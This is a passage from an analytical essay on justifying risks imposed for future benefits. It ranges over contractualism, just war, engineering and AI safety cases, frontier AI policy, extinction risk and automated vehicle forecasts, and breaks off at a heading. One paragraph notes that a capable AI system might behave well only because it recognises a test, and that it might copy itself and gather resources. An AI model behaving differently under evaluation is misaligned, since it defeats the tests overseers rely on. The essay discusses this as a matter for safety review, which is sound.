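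Frick's view also has trouble with large numbers. He imagines a mine owner who can either rescue one trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on cutting the risk of a fatal accident for 100 others from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The safety work would save two lives on average, but no other miner has a claim as strong as Jones's, so Frick would rescue Jones. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save twenty lives on average, and Jones would still have the strongest claim. Frick concedes that beyond some number the owner should let Jones die, and that contractualism needs other principles to justify this. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could use the same kind of principle to justify the vaccine that leaves about 1,000 children dead, since the alternative would leave all one million with a paralysed leg. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*,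 also finds that the ex ante view fits many, though perhaps not all, cases in which saving the most people conflicts with saving those most at risk.

### Consent and compensation

The ex ante argument requires probabilities, which the planners may not have. If the programme's chance of success lies somewhere between 5 and 40 per cent, the nationwide version could lower each citizen's chance of survival by as much as 0.5 in 100,000 or raise it by as much as 3 in 100,000. The planners therefore can't honestly tell any citizen that the programme is in his interest. Consent can justify a risk even when the probabilities are unknown. A dying patient may take an untested drug whose odds no doctor can estimate, provided that she knows this and is free to refuse.

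No government can ask ten million people for this kind of consent. If it required everyone's agreement, one objector could stop any road or sewer. If it held a vote and 60 per cent chose the closures, the other 40 per cent would run the risk against their will. A vote can authorise a government to decide, but the majority can't consent to danger on behalf of the minority. Some people say that citizens consent to their country's policies by staying, but a poor farmer may have nowhere else to go. Others appeal to what people would agree to if asked. That only predicts consent, and for the hospitals the prediction would depend on the same disputed probabilities.

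Compensation is easier to arrange. Endörfer asks what people owe Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from an aircraft. Suppose £1 million would be fair compensation for an arm. If Jeb's complaint is discounted by how unlikely the injury was beforehand, a one in a million risk is worth £1. Paying £1 to each of the ten million people under the flight paths costs as much as paying £1 million to each of the ten who will be injured, but Jeb would get only £1 for his arm. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection to ex ante contractualism. The ex post view avoids the objection because it gives Jeb a complaint about the whole injury. Endörfer also thinks the ex post view is less prohibitive than its critics suppose, because people under the flight paths have less reason to object to flights if the airlines must compensate everyone they injure.

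Nobody can compensate the dead, but the planners could support the villagers' families, and having to pay might persuade the ministry to buy more ambulances. Compensation also doesn't remove the need to ask people first. A rich man may not break a stranger's arm without permission, even if he pays for the injury afterwards.

### A fair system of risks

Hansson starts from each person's right not to be exposed to risk by others. He thinks this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's own advantage. In road traffic, the usual example, each driver endangers the others but also gets to drive, and most would rather accept the danger than give up their cars. Hansson doesn't think total benefit is enough, since a system could save many lives and still leave some people worse off.

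Suppose the 100 deaths all occur among 500,000 rural people, who each have a 1 in 5,000 risk of dying, while everyone in the country has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among the 1,000 saved. Each rural person loses more than they gain, so the programme fails the test even if it is certain to work. If air ambulances cut the deaths on the road to 25, the risk falls to 1 in 20,000 and rural people gain too. But if the programme has only a 40 per cent chance of working, their chance of being saved falls to 1 in 25,000, and they lose on balance even with the ambulances.

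A government could answer that the hospitals belong to a larger system, including rural schools, subsidies and broadband, that benefits country people overall. It may be right. A quarantined traveller, for example, loses two weeks of liberty but benefits from a practice that has protected him from other people's diseases. Still, almost anyone benefits from a system defined broadly enough, so a minister who can decide afterwards what the system includes can defend almost any risk. He should have to say beforehand which benefits he is counting and show that the exposed people receive them. The test also seems too strict in some emergencies. Few people would forbid a fire brigade to flood one farm to save a town, even if the farmer could expect no benefit from such a practice.

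### War and revolution

Armies kill people who have not consented to being killed and who gain nothing from it. Just war theory, which grew largely out of the work of medieval theologians, sets conditions for going to war. The war must have a just cause, such as defence against an invasion, and usually a legitimate authority must declare it. It must also have a reasonable prospect of success and be necessary, meaning that no less harmful course would achieve the aim. The war must be proportionate, meaning that its harm isn't excessive compared with the good it achieves.

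Necessity and success are the causal premises of the argument from future benefit. Proportionality resembles the comparison of benefit with harm, but it counts fewer benefits. For example, a government can't use new jobs in its arms factories to offset the deaths its army causes. Many theorists also count harm to a soldier who joins an unjust invasion differently from harm to a child who lives near his barracks, because the soldier's own actions have made him a fair target.

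A low chance of success already reduces the expected benefit, but making the chance of success a separate condition makes leaders defend their forecast before they promise a great victory. But the condition can also condemn people who fight with no chance of winning. The Jews who rose in the Warsaw ghetto in April 1943 could not hope to defeat the German army, and hardly anyone thinks they were wrong to fight. The men they fought had come to take them to their deaths, and those who didn't fight faced murder too. The condition makes most sense where a hopeless fight would endanger bystanders who might otherwise survive.

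Patrick Tomlin's *Subjective Proportionality* (2019) argues that comparing the expected harms on each side is too simple a way to judge proportionality when a defender doesn't know what harm she will prevent. An invented case shows one difficulty. Suppose death is ten times as bad as a broken arm. One attacker will certainly break a woman's arm, while another man has a 10 per cent chance of being a murderer and a 90 per cent chance of playing a tasteless joke. The expected harm to her is the same from each man, but killing the first would do too much to someone who is certainly guilty, while killing the second would probably kill someone who was never going to hurt her. Expected harm doesn't reflect this difference, so a general who reports only that figure should also have to say how likely it is that the people he kills posed no threat.

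In *The Ethics of Revolution and Its Implications for the Ethics of Intervention* (2013), the philosopher Allen Buchanan extends the ethics of war to revolutionaries, who face further difficulties. They usually have no parliament to authorise them, and they can't poll the people they will endanger, because the regime would arrest anyone who answered. Recruitment is also a problem, because even if everyone wants the tyrant gone, each person is safer at home while others fight. Leaders therefore have a motive to force people to join, or to provoke reprisals that make staying at home just as dangerous. Buchanan suggests that outsiders may sometimes do better to intervene early, before such a struggle develops.

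A revolutionary might answer that a tyrant shouldn't be able to veto a revolt by making it impossible to ask his subjects whether they accept the risk. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that they would have accepted it. Some may prefer a bad peace to a civil war, and they are often the people with the most to lose from the fighting. Large crowds are some evidence of support if people are free to stay away. Marchers and strikers also choose much of the danger they face, although the police may punish their families. A bomb in a market endangers people who haven't chosen the danger, including children too young to choose it.

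## Putting the justification into a safety case

Planners who have estimated a harm and decided who may bear it still have to convince people who doubt them. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe. They submit it to someone who can refuse them permission to proceed.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. Regulators began to set goals and require operators to show how they had met them, instead of laying down rules for operators to follow. Offshore oil companies began writing safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the construction industry did so after the fire at Grenfell Tower killed 72 people in 2017.

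### Claims, arguments, evidence and scope

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives are the main claims, which must be true for the system to be safe enough. The arguments break the objectives into smaller claims and explain why these would be sufficient to establish them. The evidence is test results and other observations, and the scope is the range of conditions under which the case holds. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

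Habli's team give the example of a satellite that looks for wildfires and alerts the fire service. It might miss a fire, so the engineers set out to show that it will identify 95 per cent of the active fires it photographs, locate each to within 200 metres and report it within three hours of the fire starting. It might also send crews to fires that don't exist, so it must raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Anyone can test these claims, but the engineers must also argue that a satellite that meets these targets would be safe. One that found 95 per cent of fires would still be dangerous if it always missed the ones near towns.

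Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A reviewer who distrusts a test result can then see which claims depend on it. A defeater is a finding that would overturn a claim. If a defender can't name a defeater for any of his factual claims, his justification is arbitrary.

Writing a safety case doesn't make a system safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what their writers already believe. There is also little evidence that safety cases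 prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but practitioners are not neutral.

Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who sets out to prove that a system is safe may stop looking for evidence once she has enough to support that claim. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case brings together evidence about risk throughout a system's development. This answers Greenblatt only if developers include unfavourable evidence, so a reviewer should be able to see every test they ran.

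### As low as reasonably practicable

Menon and Alexander note in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* that British law requires developers to reduce a system's overall risk as low as reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in 1949, after part of an underground road collapsed on a miner called Edwards and killed him. An employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble a precaution would take, and may refuse the precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

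Regulators often combine this rule with two limits on risk. They normally forbid activities above the upper limit and don't ask for further precautions below the lower one. Between the two, the operator must take every reasonable precaution. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million for a member of the public's yearly risk of death.

In the hospital programme, 100 deaths over five years among 500,000 rural people is a yearly risk of 1 in 25,000, which lies between the two limits. The planners must therefore consider precautions such as the air ambulances, which would cut the deaths to 25. If the ambulances cost £60 million, each death they prevent costs £800,000. A government that spends £2 million to prevent a death on the roads could hardly call that cost grossly disproportionate.

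The planners can't refuse the ambulances on the grounds that the programme will save 1,000 people, because it could save them with ambulances too. The promised benefit matters here only if the precaution would reduce it. Suppose training the crews would delay the programme by a year, and 50 people it would have saved in that time would die. The planners may count that loss, but they should still wait, because the ambulances prevent 75 deaths.

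The rule doesn't settle whether the activity is worth its remaining risk or who should bear that risk. The planners have to argue for their answers to both questions separately.

### Benefits now and benefits later

A developer can include a promised benefit as a separate claim, with its own evidence and defeater. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, require evidence that the benefit has occurred or can realistically be expected, and want the developer to keep monitoring it. They quote Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". The warning is a good reason to ask how much of a benefit depends on things that don't exist yet, although taken literally it would rule out any new treatment, since a treatment's benefits are hypothetical until someone tries it.

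Suppose a company wants hospitals to use a program that looks for tumours in X-rays. The present version is slightly worse than doctors and will cause 5 deaths before the company replaces it. The company says the next version will save 40 lives and that it needs data from the present one to build it. The next version has a 50 per cent chance of working. The company could probably get its data by running the present version alongside doctors without letting it influence treatment, so suppose there is only a 20 per cent chance that it needs hospitals to rely on the program. Using the program now then saves an average of 40 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4 lives and causes 5 deaths.

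Tests of the present version are weak evidence about the next one, which may introduce new dangers. A developer who counts the future version's benefits must also count its risks. In Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case, the developer allows for some improvement after release and has to write a new case once the system improves beyond that. If a later version is different enough to need a new case for its risks, the developer shouldn't assume its benefits in the old one.

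### Writing down who bears which risk

Menon and Alexander want developers to record ethical choices that engineers usually make without saying so. Often several designs reduce the total risk equally but expose different people to it. Suppose the hospital closures would cause 60 deaths in a northern valley and 40 in a southern one with the same population, and the planners can afford enough ambulances to prevent 40 deaths. If they prevent 20 deaths in each valley, 40 people die in the north and 20 in the south. If they make the risk equal, 30 die in each. The total is 60 either way, so the choice depends on what the planners think is fair.

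Menon and Alexander call such a policy a risk profile. They describe each risk by who is exposed to it, what causes it, and when and where the harm will appear. They suggest these descriptions could help a developer argue for a brief rise in risk in return for a longer-lasting fall, as the hospital planners are doing.

The method for automated vehicles requires the developer to show that its engineers followed a professional code, state the principles that will govern the vehicle's behaviour, and show that these suit the laws and expectations of the place where it will operate. The developer must then translate the principles into a risk profile and a design, test whether the vehicle meets them, and watch for new behaviour after release. A company that protects passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk should tell both groups.

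Stating the aim in the safety case makes it harder to change the measure of success afterwards. If the planners wrote that they were aiming for equal risk, they would have to admit the change before defending an unequal result by pointing to the total. But Menon and Alexander deliberately don't say which principles to adopt. They assume that the developer respects human rights law, which still leaves room for a company to favour its customers. Telling pedestrians about the policy allows them to protest, but someone who has to cross the road to get to work can't refuse the risk.

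### Could anyone reasonably object?

Porter and colleagues adopt principles from medical ethics. Their top claim is that nobody the system affects could reasonably reject the decision to use it, a standard they derive from social contract theories such as Scanlon's. The developer makes four arguments for this claim, and transparency supports all of them.

In the argument from beneficence, the developer identifies each group that stands to gain, what its members could gain, how likely the gain is and how much it matters to them. The argument from non-maleficence covers harms in the same way, including lost privacy and lost jobs. For autonomy, the developer has to show that the system doesn't deceive or pressure people, that they can consent or opt out, and that someone can stop the system if it goes wrong. In the argument from justice, the developer then compares who gains with who loses.

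Under this last argument, no group may bear only risk. The planners couldn't close the hospital whose machines keep 100 villagers alive, because those villagers would get nothing in return. Porter's team would also require compensation for people who bear a risk and gain very little. In the version without ambulances, where rural people gain less safety than they lose, the planners would at least have to consider what else to offer them. The team provisionally assumes that a developer that can't remove such unfair combinations of risk and benefit shouldn't deploy the system.

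Finally, specialists and the affected people or their representatives discuss what remains. They compare their judgements about particular worries with ethical principles and with technical, legal and financial facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. An independent person, perhaps an ethicist, tries to stop the most powerful parties from dominating.

That discussion matters because a minister could find any delay unpalatable and a villager any closure, and somebody has to decide which of them is being unreasonable. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still lack ways to measure many of the benefits and harms. They also leave open whether to count the miners who dig up a machine's raw materials, or people born after its use. A defender could tilt the balance by counting future generations as beneficiaries and leaving out the miners who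 are harmed, so he should have to list the affected groups before anyone estimates the total benefits and harms.

The paper also suggests that a trusted regulator may consent on behalf of people whom the developer can't ask. But a regulator or a vote can only authorise a risk, not consent to it for them, so a developer who records that these people consented is making a false claim.

### The BIG argument

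Habli and colleagues place this ethical argument at the top of a larger structure, which they call balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). The arguments below it cover the whole system in its setting, any AI model trained for one purpose, and any general-purpose model the system uses. A developer has to show how each technical test relates to a danger to someone.

One example is an AI model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can cause serious harm. When researchers tested the model on past patients' records, it recommended a large change in 35 per cent of cases, while doctors had made one in 3 per cent. After the researchers retrained it with a penalty for large changes, it recommended one in 8 per cent of cases.

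The test measures something that matters to patients, and the improvement is large. But the retrained model still recommended sudden changes more than twice as often as doctors had made them. Its developers would have to argue that some of these changes are justified, or that the model's other recommendations do enough good to make up for the danger. The 8 per cent figure isn't enough to establish either claim, so the people who weigh benefits against harms in the ethical argument would have to judge them.

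For a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, Habli's team propose a narrower claim, that the model's capabilities don't cause unacceptable outcomes. They weigh benefits only in the ethical argument about a particular use. They treat safety this way because it depends on the setting. Benefits depend on the setting too. A model that summarises medical notes might save doctors an hour a day in one hospital and mislead them in another. A developer has little evidence for any specific benefit until it says who will use the model and for what.

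Habli and colleagues explain how the parts fit together and illustrate them with separate examples, but they don't work through a complete case for one system. They say the field urgently needs case studies. Until there are some, nobody knows whether developers can follow such a large structure without turning it into paper safety.

### A fragment of the hospital case

The hospital planners could write a short case of this kind. They now propose to close the small hospitals, buy the air ambulances and protect the programme's funding by law for 25 years. Their top claim is that the programme will prevent more deaths than it causes, and that the rural people it endangers can expect to gain from it too. The case covers the present road network and assumes that most of the rural surgeons will move, so the planners must write a new case if a main road closes or the surgeons retire instead.

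| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer journeys will cause about 25 deaths, or 5 a year for five years | Ambulance trials and records of past emergencies | An independent panel attributes 11 or more deaths to the journey in one year |
| Surgeons will operate more often and get better at it | Results of all earlier hospital mergers, including the failures | No rise in operations per surgeon by the end of year 2, or no fall in complications by year 5 |
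| From year 6, the programme will prevent 50 deaths a year after surgery | A published forecast, compared with regions that keep their hospitals | An average fall of less than 25 a year over years 6 to 8 |
| No less harmful plan would save as many lives on balance | An independent study of moving only planned surgery | An estimate that the milder plan would save at least as many |
| Rural people will gain more safety than they lose | Independent estimates of the programme's chance of working | A credible estimate of 50 per cent or less |

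An auditor outside the ministry will stop the programme and reopen the hospitals if deaths on the road, surgeons' caseloads, complications or deaths after surgery match any of the findings in the table. The ministry must keep the closed buildings and their equipment in working order until the end of year 8 so that she can reopen the hospitals.

The limit of 11 deaths allows for chance. If the true average is 5 deaths a year, only about 1.4 per cent of years will have 11 or more. A limit of 6 would stop a programme that was going exactly as planned, because about two years in five would have 6 or more deaths.

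Rural people break even at a probability of 50 per cent. At that probability, their 1 in 10,000 chance of rescue is halved to 1 in 20,000, which equals their risk of dying on the road with ambulances. Without the law protecting the programme's funding, a 5 per cent yearly risk of cancellation would raise the break-even probability to about 91 per cent, even after counting the deaths that early cancellation would avoid.

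For the country as a whole, the programme breaks even if its chance of working is 2.5 per cent (25 deaths divided by 1,000 lives saved). The two research teams put that chance at 5 and 40 per cent. On either estimate, the programme prevents more deaths than it causes on average, but it leaves rural people worse off, so the planners' top claim fails before any hospital closes.

The sub-claim about a less harmful plan is also weak. Suppose moving only the planned surgery would save 900 people and depends on the same assumption about surgeons' skill. On balance, it would save 20 more lives than the closures if the assumption has a 5 per cent probability of being true, and 15 fewer if the probability is 40 per cent. By choosing the closures, the planners would cause 25 more deaths for a net gain of at most 15 lives. They could try to find better evidence or offer rural people some other benefit,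 but the case as written gives them a strong reason to choose the milder plan.

### Adding a test of direction

None of the three ethics methods uses Merleau-Ponty's distinction between progressive and regressive violence, so using it in a safety case is new. It could be useful where a government defends force by promising that less force will be needed later.

Suppose a government detains suspected insurgents without trial and says this will bring peace and restore the courts. In a safety case, it would have to claim that it is using less and less force and that the people subject to that force are gaining the power to end it. Evidence could include outside inspectors' counts of prisoners, the number of cases that ordinary courts hear, and whether opposition newspapers can publish. The government might agree in advance that the claim fails if it holds more prisoners in the third year than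 in the first, or if it closes a newspaper.

This supplies the dates and measures that Merleau-Ponty left out. A government that expects arrests to rise before they fall would have to say how high they will go and when they will peak.

But few inspectors can stop an army the way a nuclear inspector can stop a reactor by refusing to license it. If the government can arrest the people who review its case, their approval is worthless. The method is most useful for a government that still obeys its courts, or for outsiders deciding whether to keep supplying a government with weapons.

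### Frontier AI: risks in one document, benefits in another

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, have begun to use safety cases for catastrophic risks. Buhl and colleagues give a sample objective under which a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is unacceptable. They mention benefits only in passing, for example when they say that developers and society both gain if a safety case can cover more uses.

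They expected early safety cases to argue mainly that a system isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument stops working as systems improve. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) considers a hypothetical AI assistant that could give real help to someone planning large-scale harm. Its developer claims that safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold. If the estimated risk approaches that threshold, the developer must repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer's team set aside the argument that some openly released models could offset their dangers by helping society resist attacks.

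A good reason to keep benefits out of such a case is that if a developer could weigh the hope of curing every disease against a failed safety test, almost no test result would stop a release. A fixed threshold prevents this. But choosing the threshold already involves a judgement about benefits, because nobody would accept even a one in ten million chance of a disaster without some benefit in return. In other industries, regulators usually make that judgement. Where no regulator has done so, AI developers may choose their own threshold, and Buhl and colleagues say reviewers should then examine the choice.

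Feakins and colleagues object that many frontier AI safety cases focus on whether a finished system is safe to deploy. They point out that aircraft engineers judge a plane's safety by the care taken throughout its design as well as by whether it crashed in tests. Timing also affects how benefits are weighed, because a developer that has already spent heavily on training a system has a strong reason to find that the benefits justify releasing it. A safety case begun before training would at least record what the developer expected and under what conditions it said it would stop.

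Developers discuss benefits more freely elsewhere. Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind begin *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) by saying that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, promises transformative benefits. They then focus on preventing severe harm and end by outlining how their methods could support safety cases. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years.

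Amodei's forecast is more definite than a promise of abundance because he described what he meant by powerful AI, so people could in principle agree on when the five to ten years begin. But the benefits he forecast would come mostly from systems more capable than those on sale when he wrote, so the forecast is weak evidence for releasing any particular system. A company that relies on it should explain how much sooner its release would bring the cures, and why narrower medical systems couldn't deliver many of them.

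Developers also argue that someone else will build powerful AI if they don't. Anthropic has said that if the technology is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. This may be true, but every company in the race can say the same about its rivals, so the argument is no reason to prefer one company without evidence that it is safer. The argument also leaves out any effect the company has on the speed of the race.

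The argument affects when a company would stop development. According to Habli and colleagues, Anthropic used safety cases to support its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as its systems become more dangerous. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, since a pause does less good if a careless rival carries on. But the decision to stop now depends on the company's view of its rivals as well as its own safety evidence, and outsiders will find that view harder to check.

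### Risking everyone

The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that companies are entitled to take such risks at all. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. No sensible passenger would agree. Writing shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, he compares the driver's choice with the company's decision to release it. OpenAI could expect far greater benefits than five minutes, but he thinks that far more lives were at stake, that nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, and that OpenAI, unlike the driver, had not asked the people it put at risk.

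A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström takes that figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses leads to the same paradoxes as multiplying them by vast benefits. His calculation still shows a weakness in the sample objective of Buhl and colleagues. An event with a yearly probability of one in ten million causes an average of 0.0001 deaths a year if it kills 1,000 people, but 800 if it kills everyone. A developer would need a much lower probability limit for the larger disaster.

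The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a reason for accepting far more risk. Häggström reports that Aaronson would not halt AI development for a risk of extinction below 2 per cent, because humanity faces other dangers and AI might save us from them. This argument depends on how much AI would reduce those dangers. If they carry a 4 per cent chance of extinction and AI adds 2 per cent of its own, AI has to cut the original 4 per cent by more than half to make survival more likely. Someone who makes this argument should therefore say which dangers AI would reduce and by how much.

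A limit on the risk from each release is also misleading if there are many releases. If each one carries an independent 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 35 of them (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49). Humanity survived the release of GPT-5, but that tells us little about whether the release was safe enough, since humanity would have had a 98 per cent chance of surviving even if the risk of extinction had been 2 per cent.

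Häggström puts current risk well into double-digit percentages and admits that others may dispute this. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small. Their tests can't cover every situation, and a capable system might behave well only because it recognises a test. He recalls that OpenAI judged GPT-4 "probably" not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without human help, said that further research was needed, and released it. In a safety case, a reviewer could ask how likely it was that GPT-4 lacked this ability and what further research would have made the company delay the release.

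Häggström accepts that developers can't give every individual a veto. He wants democratic consent instead, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he wrote that nothing like this existed. Developers could answer that hundreds of millions of people choose to use their products, but those people accept the risk only for themselves. Developers could also answer that elected governments know about their work and could forbid it, but allowing the work doesn't amount to approving its danger if the legislature hasn't considered that danger.

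Where no law sets the threshold, the same company can choose it, write the safety case, estimate the benefits and decide whether to stop. People who disagree about how much good AI will do could still agree to divide these jobs. A legislature could set the threshold before the company trains its next system, and an outside reviewer with the power to stop the release could check the evidence.

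## Automated vehicles and the promise of fewer road deaths

In November 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a forecast about automated vehicles, meaning cars that a computer drives. They argued that the United States should allow people to buy these cars once they were somewhat safer than the average human driver, because waiting until they were nearly perfect could lead to hundreds of thousands more deaths. Robotaxis have since driven more than 200 million miles without anyone at the wheel, which provides a record to compare with the forecast.

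### RAND's 500 scenarios

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Kalra and Groves compared allowing automated vehicles when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Nobody knew how fast automated vehicles would improve, how quickly people would replace their cars, whether people would drive more, or how much safer ordinary cars would become. The researchers therefore varied these assumptions and calculated road deaths in 500 scenarios. The model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) calculates the results of whatever pace of improvement the user enters, without predicting the pace itself.

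RAND estimated that introducing automated vehicles when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, instead of waiting for safer ones, could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) reports that the earlier introduction saved more lives in nearly all scenarios in the short term and in every scenario in the long term. In many cases, the long-term difference was more than half a million lives.

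RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes one scenario through 2070. If people can buy cars that are 10 per cent safer in 2020, the cars become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives over the whole period. If regulators insist on near perfection, the cars arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives. Waiting therefore leads to 520,000 more deaths, even though people adopt the near-perfect cars faster.

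Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, an automated vehicle developer, and had worked on Google's driverless car. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the work.

### What makes waiting so costly

Kalra and Groves assumed that automated vehicles improve faster when many people use them. The vehicles' computers learn from driving on different roads and in different weather and traffic, and the small test fleets of 2017 were gaining that experience slowly.

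The number of lives saved by allowing automated vehicles early depends on how much faster they improve in everyday use than in testing. Suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year, and automated vehicles do half of all driving as soon as they go on sale. Suppose also that they become 90 per cent safer than human drivers after ten years of everyday use, but only after twenty years of testing alone. If the government allows them when they are 10 per cent safer, they save 2,000 lives a year in the first decade and 18,000 a year after that. If it waits until they are 90 per cent safer, they save nobody for twenty years, so 20,000 + 180,000 = 200,000 more people die. If testing alone could make them 90 per cent safer in ten years, waiting would lead to only 20,000 more deaths.

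In practice, buyers take decades to replace their cars, so introducing automated cars early also gives them more time to spread. Kalra and Groves accepted that deaths might be about the same whether the cars were introduced early or later if they could improve rapidly without widespread use, but they thought such improvement implausible.

The same reasoning could justify selling cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. If the first cars in the example were 10 per cent more dangerous, they would cause 20,000 extra deaths in the first decade. But if using them made the cars 90 per cent safer than human drivers ten years sooner, they would save 180,000 lives in the second decade.

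| First cars on sale | Cars improve faster in everyday use | Testing improves them just as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent safer than human drivers | Early sale saves 200,000 lives | Early sale saves 20,000 lives |
| 10 per cent more dangerous | Early sale saves 160,000 lives | Early sale costs 20,000 lives |

On these figures, selling the more dangerous cars would, on average, prevent as many deaths as it causes if there were a one in nine chance that everyday use speeds up their improvement. Kalra and Groves didn't propose selling such cars. But the arithmetic doesn't rule it out, so the requirement that a car already be safer than a human driver needs a different defence.

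### A positive risk balance

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held in 2017 that governments may license automated vehicles only if they promise less harm than human driving, a requirement known as a positive risk balance. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, the philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) defend a similar rule. They argue that drivers may risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to risk other people's, so it is unethical to sell a driverless car until it is safer than a human driver. Once it is safer, they conclude, the law should forbid people to drive, because human drivers would then endanger others needlessly, as drunk drivers do now.

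In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen accept a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. They argue that an average can hide a risk transfer, a change that lowers total risk while raising it for some people. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote that a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, although it saves 900 lives on balance. They also imagine cars that halve road deaths, but where everyone still killed is a child getting on or off a school bus.

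Someone who judges the cars by their average safety could object that banning Goodall's car would kill 900 people to protect 100. This is a serious objection to a rule that gives every group a veto, but Koopman and Widen mainly want companies to fix patterns of harm that they could avoid at reasonable cost. A company that knows its cars hit pedestrians can often change the software or the routes. Hansson's criterion would also require that pedestrians who never ride in the cars gain from the system that endangers them.

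The rule needs to be applied carefully because Koopman and Widen list several vulnerable groups, including road workers, cyclists, old people and wearers of distinctive ethnic clothing. If a regulator tests twenty independent groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear worse off when none is. The regulator should therefore choose the groups beforehand and confirm any bad result with new data.

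On one view, selling cars that aren't yet safe is another transfer of risk. People on the road today face more danger so that people on the road later can face less.

Koopman and Widen also think a good average safety record shouldn't excuse negligence. A court wouldn't acquit a surgeon who killed a pedestrian while driving drunk just because she had saved a thousand patients, and they would judge a computer that runs a red light the same way. Their argument is convincing for compensation and blame, but it doesn't settle whether to keep such cars on the road, because removing them would leave more of the driving to people, who also run red lights.

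### Can anyone prove a 10 per cent gain?

To claim a positive risk balance, a company has to know how dangerous human drivers would be in the same conditions. Koopman and Widen describe a new automated car that drives in fair weather on empty city streets, while the average for human drivers includes driving in snow, drunk drivers and twelve-year-old cars. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. An error in the comparison could easily be larger than a 10 per cent gain in safety.

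Differences in equipment can also distort the comparison. If every automated car has automatic emergency braking and most older cars don't, the braking may account for the whole improvement in safety, even if the computer driver causes more crashes. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature crashed an estimated 11 per cent more often with it on than with it off. The makers could still say that these cars were safer than the average car, even though people would have been safer still with the automatic braking and without the automation feature.

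Even with a perfect comparison, a small gain in safety would take a long time to detect because deaths are rare. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one death per 74 million miles. A fleet that really was 10 per cent safer would have to drive about 26 billion miles to have an even chance of showing this at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 350 deaths over that distance. Earlier research at RAND concluded that proving safety by road tests before deployment would take decades or longer.

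So anyone applying the 10 per cent rule would have to rely on less serious crashes, simulations and engineering standards rather than on counts of deaths. Kalra herself asked how anyone would know that a car had reached a given level of safety. She also did not insist on 10 per cent. She thought the right threshold probably lay somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry.

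### Other ways to save the same lives

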